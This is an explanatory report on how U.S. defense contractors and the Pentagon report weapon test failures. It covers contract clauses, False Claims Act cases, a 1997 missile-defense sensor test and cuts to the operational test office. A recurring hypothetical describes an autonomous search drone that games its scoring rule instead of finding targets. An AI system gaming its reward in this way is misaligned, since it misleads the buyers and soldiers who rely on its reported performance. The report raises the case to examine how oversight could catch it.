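Most of these duties depend on clauses that contracting officers must insert in standard contracts but can leave out of other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the FAR and its supplements. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper."

GAO doesn't go through the reporting clauses one by one, but the effect of the exemption is fairly clear:

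| Duty or power | Standard contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver test reports | If the contract lists them | If the agreement lists them |
| Order more data later | If the contract has the deferred ordering clause | Only if negotiated |
| Report safety problems within 72 hours | Yes, for weapon systems | Only if negotiated |
| Report bad parts within 60 days | Yes, with exceptions for commercial and other purchases | Only if negotiated |
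| Report aircraft damage and mishaps | Yes, with the gaps described above | Only if negotiated |
| Submit to the Defense Department's mishap rules | When the department's people, property or operations are involved | The same |
| Avoid false claims for payment | Yes | Yes |

The Defense Department committed over $18 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016. Over $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes, and the rest was for production. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made the agreements the default for programs on the software pathway, where a lot of autonomy software is likely to be developed.

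The flexibility can help attract companies that have never sold to the military, often because of its accounting rules and its demands for intellectual property. Some of them write very good software. A careful agreements officer can also negotiate better terms than the standard ones, such as live access to the company's simulator, but only if the officer thinks of it and the company agrees.

Ten of the 18 weapon efforts that GAO examined had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted more insight into costs. Switching restores the reporting clauses, but by then much of the early testing is over. The new contract's deferred ordering clause wouldn't cover the old test logs, because the company created them under a different agreement.

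It can be difficult to find out which company did the work. About half of the prototype money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities with a manager that passes on the funds. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records in the federal spending database for fiscal 2023 and 2024, and 395 wrongly listed the manager as the company doing the work. However, section 4022 of title 10 normally requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the company's records.

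### The False Claims Act

A company that hides a test failure to get paid risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or uses a false record to support one. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Because the act covers demands for money "whether under a contract or otherwise," it also applies to payments under other transaction agreements.

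A company acts "knowingly" if it knows the truth, deliberately avoids learning it or recklessly disregards it. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness don't count. Managers who order engineers not to look at the drone's footage could meet this standard, but managers who never thought of looking probably would not.

A contractor can also commit fraud by omission. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if its bill makes specific statements about what it provided but doesn't disclose that it broke a requirement, and the omission makes those statements misleading. The requirement must be material, or important enough to affect the decision to pay. If officials knew about the breach and kept paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. A program office that tolerates a known fault can therefore weaken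 a later fraud case, even if the operational testers and Congress never heard about it.

Larger contracts also include a clause, FAR 52.203-13, that requires the company to tell the agency's inspector general if it has credible evidence that someone violated the False Claims Act in connection with the contract.

Many cases under the False Claims Act start with an insider, because the act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, as an engineer at TRW did over a missile defense sensor. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case, and courts often extend the seal, sometimes for years. If the government joins and wins or settles, the insider usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money. If the government declines and the insider wins or settles, the share is 25 to 30 percent. A federal judge in Florida ruled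 in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

An insider can also report a problem without suing. Section 4701 of title 10 prohibits defense contractors from punishing employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement or waste, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees are protected only if they disclose it to someone on a list that includes members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, officials who oversee the contract, and company managers who investigate misconduct, but not journalists.

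An employee who suffers reprisals can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and can go to court if the department refuses a remedy or takes more than 210 days. The False Claims Act also offers reinstatement and double back pay to people who lose their jobs for trying to stop a violation. These rights are valuable, but they apply only after the employee has already lost something. They are also harder to use for an engineer who thinks that the drone is exploiting its scoring rule than for one who knows that the company faked a result. The first engineer may have no broken law to point to, because the company may have kept every promise in the contract.

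### Gun sights and flares

Two settlements show how long a company can go without reporting a known failure. In both cases, the government alleged that the manufacturer kept selling a product it knew could not perform as promised.

EOTech, then part of the defense company L-3 Communications, made holographic gun sights for the military, the FBI and other agencies. It advertised them as working from −40 to 140 degrees Fahrenheit and in humid conditions. According to the government's complaint, the company knew as early as 2006 that the sights performed badly in cold and humidity. It also learned that the aiming point moved when the temperature changed, so a soldier who adjusted the sight in a warm building could miss in the snow. The company did not disclose that drift until 2015, after the FBI had found it independently and confronted the company.

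In November 2015, L-3, EOTech and EOTech's president agreed to pay $25.6 million. The government filed the lawsuit and settled it at the same time, so no court ruled on liability, but the defendants accepted responsibility for some of the conduct in the complaint. By then, according to the government, the company had known of a problem for about nine years.

The other case was about flares that aircraft drop by parachute to light the ground at night. They burn at more than 3,000 degrees for over five minutes, and the specification required them to survive a ten-foot drop without igniting or exploding. The government alleged that from 2000 to 2006 ATK Launch Systems delivered flares that couldn't pass that test, and that the company knew this when it asked for payment.

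An employee, Kendall Dye, revealed the problem by suing under the False Claims Act in 2006. ATK settled in April 2012 for almost $37 million, including $21 million in cash and about $16 million in repairs to some 76,000 flares that the government still held. Dye received $4.5 million. The settlement included no finding or admission of liability. The allegations took up to six years to reach the government through the lawsuit, and the case took another six to resolve.

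Two cases can't show how often companies hide failures, because nobody can count the failures that stayed hidden. But both of these failures were easy to demonstrate once somebody looked. The FBI owned the sights and could heat and cool them, and anyone who could drop a flare ten feet while standing at a safe distance could repeat the ATK test. A buyer could check the search drone almost as easily by parking trucks in the valley and counting how many it finds.

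## A missile defense sensor test in 1997 and how its failures were reported

A missile defense test in June 1997 was much harder to check than the gun sights or the flares. It took place in space, the sensor had less than a minute to observe its targets, and the result depended on weeks of analysis by the companies that had built the equipment. Those companies reported what went wrong, but they did not put the main problems in writing until April 1998.

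On February 28, 2002, GAO published two reports, both titled *Missile Defense*, that reconstructed who told whom about the test's failures, and when. GAO wrote GAO-02-124 for Representative Edward Markey, and GAO-02-125 for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman, who had asked about allegations of fraud.

### Nine objects in space

The Defense Department was developing a kill vehicle, the part of a defensive missile that steers itself into an incoming warhead above the atmosphere and destroys it by collision. An enemy might release balloons and other decoys along with the warhead. Like the search drone, the kill vehicle would have to pick out the right object without a human's help.

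Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build the missile defense system's kill vehicle. Boeing made an infrared sensor for its version, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software for telling warheads from decoys, which engineers call discrimination. Program officials named the first flight of Boeing's sensor Integrated Flight Test 1A.

A rocket carried the sensor past nine objects: a mock warhead, five balloons and three lightweight replicas. According to GAO, the analysis then went through several steps:

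1. The sensor turned the infrared radiation from each object into an electrical signal, digitized it and sent it to a recorder on the ground.
2. Boeing processed the signals further. One of its engineers tracked the objects by hand, because TRW's automatic tracking software wasn't ready.
3. TRW's software extracted certain features from each signal and compared them with reference data, which are predictions of how each object should look at each point in the flight.
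4. The software ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

TRW reported that the mock warhead came first.

Program officials regarded the flight as an experiment to find out whether the sensor would work in space, whether its calibration was accurate and whether it could detect small differences in infrared radiation. They didn't intend the test to show that the sensor met its requirements. They added the trial of TRW's software just before launch. The flight was the first of 21 planned, so some faults were to be expected.

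### A warm sensor and a noisy power supply

An obstruction in the gas flow impaired the cooling mechanism, so the sensor's detectors ran 20 to 30 percent hotter than Boeing wanted. The heat and the power supply both added noise to the signals. The rocket also turned more slowly than a kill vehicle would, and software meant to remove background noise sometimes removed a target's whole signal as well.

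The sensor therefore detected many objects that weren't there. Its false alarm rate was more than 200 times the level Boeing's requirements allowed, though GAO didn't publish that level.

GAO hired sensor experts at Utah State University to assess the sensor's problems. They found that the warm detectors cut its detection range by about 7 percent and made its measurements less precise, especially in one of its two infrared bands. They attributed most of the false alarms to the power supply. They judged that the sensor's performance was not extremely degraded and that Boeing's design was sound. But they didn't evaluate discrimination, which depends on accurate measurements, so their conclusion doesn't extend to TRW's claim about the warhead.

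Boeing, not the government, had set the requirements for the flight. Boeing and program officials knew before launch that the sensor had problems, and Boeing decided in advance not to judge it by most of those requirements. The companies still reported some results against them, including that the sensor had exceeded its required detection range. But Boeing's specification called for the sensor to reach that range while also meeting its limits on missed targets and false alarms. The range figure means little by itself, because a sensor that reacts to almost anything can detect a real target early while also reporting many that don't exist. Boeing's chief scientist told GAO that the flight wasn't a suitable way to assess whether the sensor could meet the range requirement.

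### What the companies put in writing

The companies disclosed the results in four documents:

| Date | Document | Main points that were new in writing |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | "45-day" report, a set of briefing charts | The test achieved its main objectives, and TRW's software picked out the mock warhead |
| August 22, 1997 | "60-day" report | The sensor didn't cool properly, the power supply was noisy, there were many false alarms, and some data were lost while the rocket turned |
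| December 11, 1997 | Briefing for the government office managing the contract | The sensor had a low probability of detection, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, the software had little confidence about two objects, and another object rose sharply in the ranking near the end |
| April 1, 1998 | Revised addendum to the 60-day report | The discrimination result came from about one-third of the target signals and a reduced set of reference data, and a module for filling gaps in the signals hadn't worked properly |

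David Walker (2003), then head of GAO, explained in a letter to Berman that the contract required the first two reports. The government therefore received a fairly long list of hardware faults about two months after the flight.

The body of the 60-day report disclosed the faults, but its summary praised the sensor's "excellent" performance and described all the subsystems as working normally. The summary described the cooling mechanism as somewhat below expectations but good enough for the sensor to operate. The report also stated that the sensor had met its requirement for probability of detection. In December the same companies described that probability as lower than expected, and Boeing's chief scientist later told GAO that the flight had been too short to measure it accurately.

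The most important correction came in the April addendum, which disclosed that TRW's software had analyzed only about a third of the signals. The companies had been reporting since August that the software could tell the warhead from the decoys in this test, but they had left this limitation out of their written reports for more than seven months.

The companies had a respectable reason for leaving out most of the rest of the data. Early in the flight, the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and it kept losing the targets. TRW had designed its software to drop an object after a gap in the data, so each interruption would have made the software start again. Boeing therefore concentrated on the later period, when the signals were continuous. The companies then had to cut the reference data to the same period, because the software compares each signal with a prediction for the same moment.

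It is harder to explain why the companies excluded the last few seconds of data. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, alleged that TRW did so because the software was choosing a decoy by then. A government review team said the objects were leaving the sensor's field of view, but GAO found that the companies had dropped several seconds of data from before that happened. Boeing told GAO that the images were blurring as the sensor flew past, which wouldn't happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. GAO couldn't confirm that blurring accounted for all the missing data.

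The addendum included a few of those extra seconds, during which one decoy started to climb the ranking, but the mock warhead still came first. GAO couldn't tell what the software would have chosen with the remaining data. TRW officials said that a newer version of the software had processed a larger set of signals in August 1997 and had also picked the mock warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the 60-day report.

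Engineers often have to discard bad data. If fog covered the search drone's camera for two-thirds of a flight, it could be reasonable to measure truck detection in the clear third, as long as the report disclosed this. An Army buyer told only that the drone found the truck would have a very different idea of what it could do than one who also knew that the analysis covered a third of the flight.

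### Who was watching

The contract belonged to the Ground Based Interceptor Project Management Office, part of the missile defense program office. Its officials told GAO that they had known about the problems much earlier than the documents suggest. According to them and to Nichols Research, which gave the office technical support, Boeing and TRW had described everything in meetings in late August 1997, including what later appeared in the December briefing and the April addendum. Neither the officials nor the companies could produce a document confirming this.

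The project office's deputy manager told GAO that his office hadn't passed the oral reports to anyone else in the Defense Department, because it was the office responsible for Boeing's contract. The office had concluded that the problems were typical of early tests, easy to correct and no threat to the reported success of the mission.

That judgment may have been right. But if the meetings happened as the officials remembered, a small group knew the whole story within about two months, while anyone else in the department had to rely on written reports that left out parts of it.

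The project office had three main ways of learning what was happening at the companies. It had one engineer at Boeing, who could report problems but couldn't give the companies technical direction. Nichols attended technical meetings, commented on test reports and sometimes evaluated the companies' technology. And Boeing was supposed to oversee TRW.

Boeing's contract required it to declare that its technical data were complete and accurate "to the best of its knowledge and belief." Boeing officials told GAO that they didn't have to verify TRW's analysis of the flight and only had to check that it seemed reasonable. Boeing and the project office both relied on TRW's expertise, so the government was depending mostly on TRW to determine whether TRW's own software could find the warhead.

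Competition between Boeing and Raytheon made close supervision harder. The project office didn't want to help one company more than the other, so it mainly checked that each was following its contract. The deputy manager described this as "insight" into the companies' work rather than oversight.

### "Success" and "excellent"

GAO concluded that the companies had disclosed the test's key results and limitations, and it did not find that anyone had concealed the failures. Together, the companies' reports gave officials at the project office and Nichols enough information to understand what had happened.

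GAO criticized the language of the 60-day report, which called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" without defining either word. GAO asked Boeing how it could describe the sensor that way when the sensor had run too warm, had a noisy power supply and detected many false targets. Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data under those conditions, and that the test had met all its objectives.

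"Excellent, considering that the cooling failed" is a sensible thing for one engineer to tell another, but an official who read only "excellent" might think the sensor was nearly ready to use. GAO warned that such subjective terms made people more likely to interpret the results differently or misunderstand them.

People interpreted GAO's findings differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, TRW said GAO had found that the company "acted properly" and had not withheld or manipulated key data. The newspaper itself wrote that the flight had shown that the prototype couldn't tell a mock warhead from decoys, whereas GAO had written that nobody had independently verified the companies' claim that it could. Berman's office also went further than GAO in a 2003 press release, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, which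 said GAO had validated many of Schwartz's concerns.

The documents support a narrower criticism, that the companies disclosed the problems late, in pieces and partly in vague terms. The delay mattered because Boeing's kill vehicle was still in competition. If Boeing's version had gone on to an intercept test in, say, late 1997, officials outside the project office would probably not have known that a decoy had risen in the ranking or how little of the data TRW had used.

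GAO published its findings too late to affect the choice of kill vehicle. Boeing had become the program's lead contractor in April 1998 and had selected Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The Defense Department had stopped funding Boeing's version in mid-2000. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the findings had no bearing on the current program. GAO's work took about 18 months, almost four of which it spent waiting for the program office to release important documents.

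### Nira Schwartz's lawsuit

TRW hired Schwartz as a senior engineer in September 1995. She helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, a planned addition to the discrimination software that was supposed to extract more features from each object's signal. In February 1996 she told TRW that tests had shown it couldn't do this, and demanded that the company inform the Defense Department and Rockwell, whose part of the project Boeing later took over. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act.

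Schwartz's original complaint came more than a year before the flight and concerned a filter that TRW removed in October 1996. TRW said the filter needed more computing power than the kill vehicle had. Schwartz later added allegations about the main discrimination software and about the reports on the 1997 test.

Nichols tested its own version of the filter in 1996 and partly agreed with her, finding that the filter couldn't extract features without a great deal of prior information about the signal. But Nichols had pieced its version together from documents, because the project office was limiting contact with the competing companies. GAO reported that Nichols corrected its version after talking to TRW's engineers in 1998, and found that the filter could perform well against the simpler threats expected in the near term.

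Schwartz's lawsuit also led the Justice Department to ask the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, to investigate her allegations. She helped its investigators for more than two years. Questions from them, the project office and Nichols led Boeing to revise the addendum of April 1998. Walker wrote that GAO had no evidence that the companies had made their earlier disclosures in response to Schwartz. Still, the admission about one-third of the signals came partly because the investigators brought in by her lawsuit were asking about the 60-day report.

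In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join the case. It relied mainly on technical reviews by Nichols and by a team of government-funded scientists. It also considered a letter in which the Army command that had awarded the contract argued that this kind of research contract required only the company's "best efforts." An Army legal office recommended staying out too, but its officials told GAO that they remembered very little about the case, and its attorney hadn't read either technical review.

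Schwartz continued on her own. In January 2000 federal judge Richard Paez disqualified her from suing on the government's behalf and dismissed her first claim (*U.S. ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc.*, 2000). Some of the case must have survived, because she was still pursuing it two years later. In early 2003 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit to protect state secrets, but did not argue that her claims were wrong. Berman's office objected that GAO had managed to publish a report on the same test. The litigation was over by 2006, apparently without a trial.

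Schwartz lost a separate suit against Raytheon for a similar reason. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co.* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because she hadn't shown that the parties could argue the case without secret material. When a whistleblower's evidence is classified, a court may never decide whether she was right.

### Three reviews and no independent answer

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard about Schwartz's claims and analyzed the flight himself. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. He accused the program office and its contractors of hiding this by tampering with the flight data and changing their analysis. He also alleged that officials had cut the number of decoys in later tests to conceal the sensor's weakness.

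Officials did make the later tests easier. They had planned to use nine objects in the first two attempts to hit a warhead but used only two, the mock warhead and one large balloon. GAO found that they made the change because an outside panel had advised the department to prove that it could hit a simple target before adding decoys. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine objects, Boeing and TRW wanted four, and one senior official objected that the system needed a fuller test. The panel's advice was reasonable, but hits against such a simple set of targets could provide little evidence that the system could tell a warhead from decoys.

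Postol's claim that the system couldn't distinguish a warhead from a decoy was harder to resolve, because none of the official reviews had independently repeated TRW's analysis.

Nichols ran TRW's software on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirements in 45. But in every case, Nichols gave the software perfect information about how the warhead and decoys would look, and the simulated threats were simpler than the objects in the real flight. Nichols had the raw signals from the flight and had planned to use them. Its engineers told GAO that the work would take about two weeks once they had all the information they needed, but Nichols never did it, citing limited resources.

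The criminal investigator doubted that a support contractor could be fully objective, so the program office requested a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group of scientists from federally funded research centers. Five of them worked on the review. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions and got essentially the same results as TRW. They also called TRW's software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the real objects didn't look as predicted.

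But the team started with signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, covering the same one-third of the data, and built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Its work was therefore a useful check on TRW's calculations but a weak check on their inputs. GAO said the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

A member of the team defended this approach by pointing out that Schwartz hadn't accused anyone of tampering with the raw data. That was a fair answer to her allegations. Postol did make that accusation, but more than a year after the team had finished.

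GAO didn't process the raw signals either, because it lacked the engineers and computers. It wrote that it could not attest to the accuracy of TRW's claims.

### A GAO analyst's complaint

Subrata Ghoshroy, a technical adviser on GAO's investigation, wrote to Berman in December 2005 that the 2002 report had misled Congress. Berman's office published the letter in April 2006 with *GAO Analyst Confides to Congressman Berman that GAO Missile Defense Study Was Grossly Mishandled* (2006). Ghoshroy argued that the cooling failure had probably invalidated the test, that the companies had made false statements about its success, and that GAO had withheld or skewed its team's findings. He also doubted that the undocumented August 1997 meeting had taken place.

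GAO (2006) rejected almost all of this in a letter to Grassley and Berman. It said that all its other technical staff disagreed with Ghoshroy, that he had signed off on the report, and that three internal reviews hadn't substantiated his allegations. The reviews were not fully independent, because current or former GAO officials ran all three. But some of Ghoshroy's claims were hard to reconcile with the evidence. He told The Harvard Crimson that the sensor had collected no data, whereas the experts from Utah State had found its performance degraded, but not extremely.

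His complaint about GAO's choice of question was stronger. Berman and Grassley had asked whether TRW or anyone connected with it had falsified or covered up test results. GAO changed the question to whether the companies had disclosed the key results and limitations. It explained that it avoided ruling on matters before a court, but admitted that it should have communicated the change better and shouldn't have accepted the request while Schwartz's suit was pending.

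GAO also wrote that it had seen no concrete evidence that the companies had intentionally hidden key results. That finding carries some weight after such a long investigation. But GAO had chosen not to determine whether the companies had made false claims, so TRW was wrong to treat the report as an exoneration.

GAO replied to questions about the August meeting that it had relied mainly on documents and treated the oral accounts as supplementary. This defends its main finding well, because the key problems were all in writing by April 1998, but it doesn't settle when the government first knew about them. The only evidence that the project office learned in August 1997 how little of the data TRW had used is what officials and Nichols staff remembered of an undocumented meeting.

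## What the Pentagon's operational test office sees and publishes

The companies ran the 1997 sensor flight as an experiment, and the operational test office had no legal right to send observers to it. Congress did not give the office that right for missile defense tests until 2008, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. For most other weapons, the office's main work still begins with operational testing.

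### Why Congress created the office

In the early 1980s, a group of Pentagon insiders worked with journalists to publicize weapons that had failed their tests. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* (2025), a think tank's critique of recent changes to testing, says the stories convinced members of both parties that the services weren't telling them the whole truth. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas proposed a testing office outside the acquisition bureaucracy to stop "the students from writing their own exam" and then grading it. Pentagon leaders and the defense industry objected, but the Senate approved the idea 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). President Reagan signed it into law in September 1983.

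The office took on live-fire testing in 1986, after a dispute over the Bradley, the Army's new armored troop carrier. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who supervised weapon tests, had ordered a test with Soviet weapons against a Bradley full of fuel and ammunition. According to the Stimson Center, soldiers swapped the ammunition for cans of water the night before the test. After that, an accurate record would have shown the Bradley taking a hit without blowing up, and nobody would have needed to falsify a measurement.

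### The Sergeant York gun

The office's first big case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun meant to travel with tanks and protect them from planes and helicopters. Ford Aerospace built it for the Army by putting two 40-millimeter guns and a radar on an old tank chassis. Company and Army tests went well enough for the Army to start buying it in 1982, but there were also failures, which Warren's office lists among the scandals that led Congress to create the testing office.

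In 1985, soldiers operated the gun in mock battles. The office's first director, John Krings, reported that it was not operationally effective because it didn't adequately protect the troops around it. He also found that it spent too much time out of action, although he thought it improved on the Army's existing gun. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The Stimson Center credits the office's finding with prompting the cancellation, though the gun already had many other critics.

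The good test results and the bad verdict could both have been accurate. A gun can hit a target that flies straight and level, meet its accuracy requirement and still leave tanks exposed to a helicopter that rises above the trees for a few seconds. A specification test measures only the gun's performance, so it takes an operational test to measure whether the tanks survive. An operational test is probably also the best chance of detecting the failure of the search drone that photographs valleys, because soldiers ordered to destroy the trucks will notice that the drone hasn't found any.

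The office's reporting depends a lot on who runs it. The Stimson Center, citing a 1988 GAO report, says that some directors have authorized compromised tests and incomplete or inaccurate reports. The President can remove a director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The office had no Senate-confirmed director when it published its latest annual report in March 2026. Carroll Quade signed the report as the official performing the director's duties.

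### From a test plan to a report

Once a program is on the oversight list, its managers need DOT&E's approval for an overall test strategy and then for individual operational tests. DOT&E checks whether a plan would put typical users on realistic missions, with production-quality weapons, believable threats and properly validated simulations, and whether there is enough money to carry it out.

In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the office approved 28 strategies and 87 test plans. It rejected one of each because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations. Many approvals came with conditions, such as testing every intended capability or covering arctic and tropical weather.

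The director decides how many weapons a major program must buy for operational testing, but under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the program must pay for the required tests from its own budget. A program manager who agrees to ten more test missions against enemy jamming may have less money left to fix software.

The office can send observers to the test, and the service must promptly report the results. The office's action officers, who each follow particular programs, then judge whether the testing was adequate. They also rate the weapon on several qualities:

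- effectiveness, or whether troops can accomplish their missions with it
- suitability, which includes reliability, safety and training
- survivability, or whether it can withstand attacks, including cyberattacks

This judgment can draw on any company flights that the testers accept and on a company-built simulator for situations that nobody can stage, such as fifty drones searching a city under heavy jamming. A detection rate in the final evaluation could therefore combine soldiers' flights, company flights and simulated flights, and a reader would need the underlying data to separate them. Early company results also help testers decide where to look for problems.

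If the military decides to use a major weapon before the full-production decision, the director must report on it as soon as practicable. The director also writes an annual report, which must cover any waivers of testing requirements and any concerns about them. The services can comment on the annual report, but the director can publish it without their comments.

### The fiscal 2025 results

DOT&E published 43 reports in fiscal 2025. Of these, 28 were evaluations of particular systems, one was a classified assessment of missile defense, and 14 were special reports or reports for Congress. The evaluations found fewer effective and suitable systems than in earlier years, but a larger share that could survive an attack:

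| Finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness, the office rated four as partly effective and three as not effective.

The drop from 53 to 36 percent is weak evidence that weapons are getting worse. If each system still had a 53 percent chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one year in five. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to luck, because the same calculation gives about a 6 percent chance of a drop that large. But the weapons that finish testing in a given year aren't a random sample, so even that drop may reflect which programs finished that year.

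The totals in the table are well below 28 because in many evaluations the office didn't reach a verdict on every quality. In 10 of them, the office had too little data from early fielding or early operational testing to make a full assessment, so it could comment only on progress. In eight, it hadn't planned to judge at least one quality, because an earlier report had covered it or it was outside the evaluation's scope.

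Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the office didn't expect to have enough data until early 2027 to judge how effective Dark Eagle, the Army's long-range hypersonic missile, would be in combat. The office also didn't know whether the missile could withstand a cyberattack.

The office also graded the tests themselves, finding them adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The results were similar in the previous nine years. Safety restrictions limited some tests, and some ranges couldn't reproduce combat conditions. In other cases, the simulations were inadequate, the tested weapon differed from the one going to the troops, or the military had started fielding the weapon before any operational testing. If the Army fielded the search drone before operational testing, soldiers might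 discover its trick in combat.

### What the public can read

The office can classify details that would help an enemy, and often it should. When the Navy set off explosions near the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* in 2021 to test how well it would hold up, the office reported several "survivability improvement opportunities" but classified the specifics, so readers could learn that the ship had weaknesses but not whether they were in a pump or the hull, for example.

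Controlled unclassified information is material that isn't classified but that the government still restricts. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon decided to include such information in an edition of the annual report for officials and lawmakers, and to publish a less specific edition for the public. Warren urged the Secretary to reverse the decision, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. The Pentagon dropped the idea after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

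In December 2022, Congress amended section 139 to require the director to accompany any classified or controlled report to Congress with a version that has no handling restrictions. The section doesn't specify how much detail that version must contain. The director could probably comply by stating that an autonomous system had "performance shortfalls in some conditions," without explaining that it had learned to satisfy its scoring rule.

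On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now needed a Defense Department access card to open them. A defense official told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

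That worry is reasonable because AI systems are good at combining scattered facts, but hiding old reports does little to address it, since anyone could have downloaded them years ago. POGO found that many of the files were still available on the department's website on August 17 to anyone who knew the address, and it posted its own archive. Withholding new reports would keep more information from adversaries, but also from voters and most of the engineers who might spot a pattern across programs. The official didn't make clear whether future reports would be public.

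The removal may also be illegal. POGO cites a law that requires the department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Secretary to restore the reports and answer questions by August 26.

### The May 2025 reorganization

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, so the office may have lost more contractors than civilian employees.

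Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things. The magazine and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* start from 94 employees. Military Times and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* start from 126 civilian positions, some vacant, based on GAO's June 2026 review of the reorganization. A table in the same review adds up to 89.

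| Source | Before | After | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense One | 94 | 45 | Employees. The later figure is 30 civilians and 15 service members |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | About 94 | 46 | The same, plus one senior executive |
| Military Times and Breaking Defense | 126 | 30 | Authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled before the cut |
| GAO's table | 89 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 | Authorized civilian positions, listed by team |

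The starting total in GAO's table is 37 positions lower than the figure of 126, and the table includes no explanation for the difference. Some of the missing positions may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganization abolished.

The table shows that the office partly recovered, but unevenly. By January 2026, the cyber team had nine positions, one fewer than before the cuts. But the air and land warfare teams, which would probably handle an Army drone, had gone from a combined 33 positions to 11. Military Times reports that the office recovered to 45 positions in September 2025.

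The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. (POGO counted a drop from 251 to 152, apparently using lists from different dates.) The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Military Times reports that GAO found several reasons for the removals, including completed tests, canceled programs, merged entries and decisions by the office that a program no longer needed oversight. Those decisions could easily reflect a staff shortage, but the published figures don't show how many removals they account for.

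Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found that several prominent programs, including the Army's new squad rifle, stayed on the July 2025 oversight list but with less scrutiny, limited to live-fire review.

The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route that an autonomous system might well take. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to expand its oversight of middle-tier programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements.

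The action officers also said that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise (in electronic warfare, for example), or both. They thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know the workload firsthand. GAO reported this as a risk and didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

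The most concrete disruption was to data access, which a legal right to see every record in the department does not guarantee. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, manages the department's central collection of raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, action officers had trouble getting that data for about two months, just as they were taking over programs from colleagues who had lost their jobs. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified work.

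GAO also found that lower-ranking action officers had taken on the duties of the office's deputy directors in addition to their own. The deputies had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. An action officer may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

### The case for the cuts, and the case against

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year, and the Pentagon added that they would return the office to its original purpose as an oversight body and place more trust in the services.

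The case for cutting the office has some merit, because the services plan and run the tests and write their own evaluations, which makes the office's assessment a second opinion. A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, and that they would worry more about a change in testing standards. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome," and that scaling back its expanded role might make sense.

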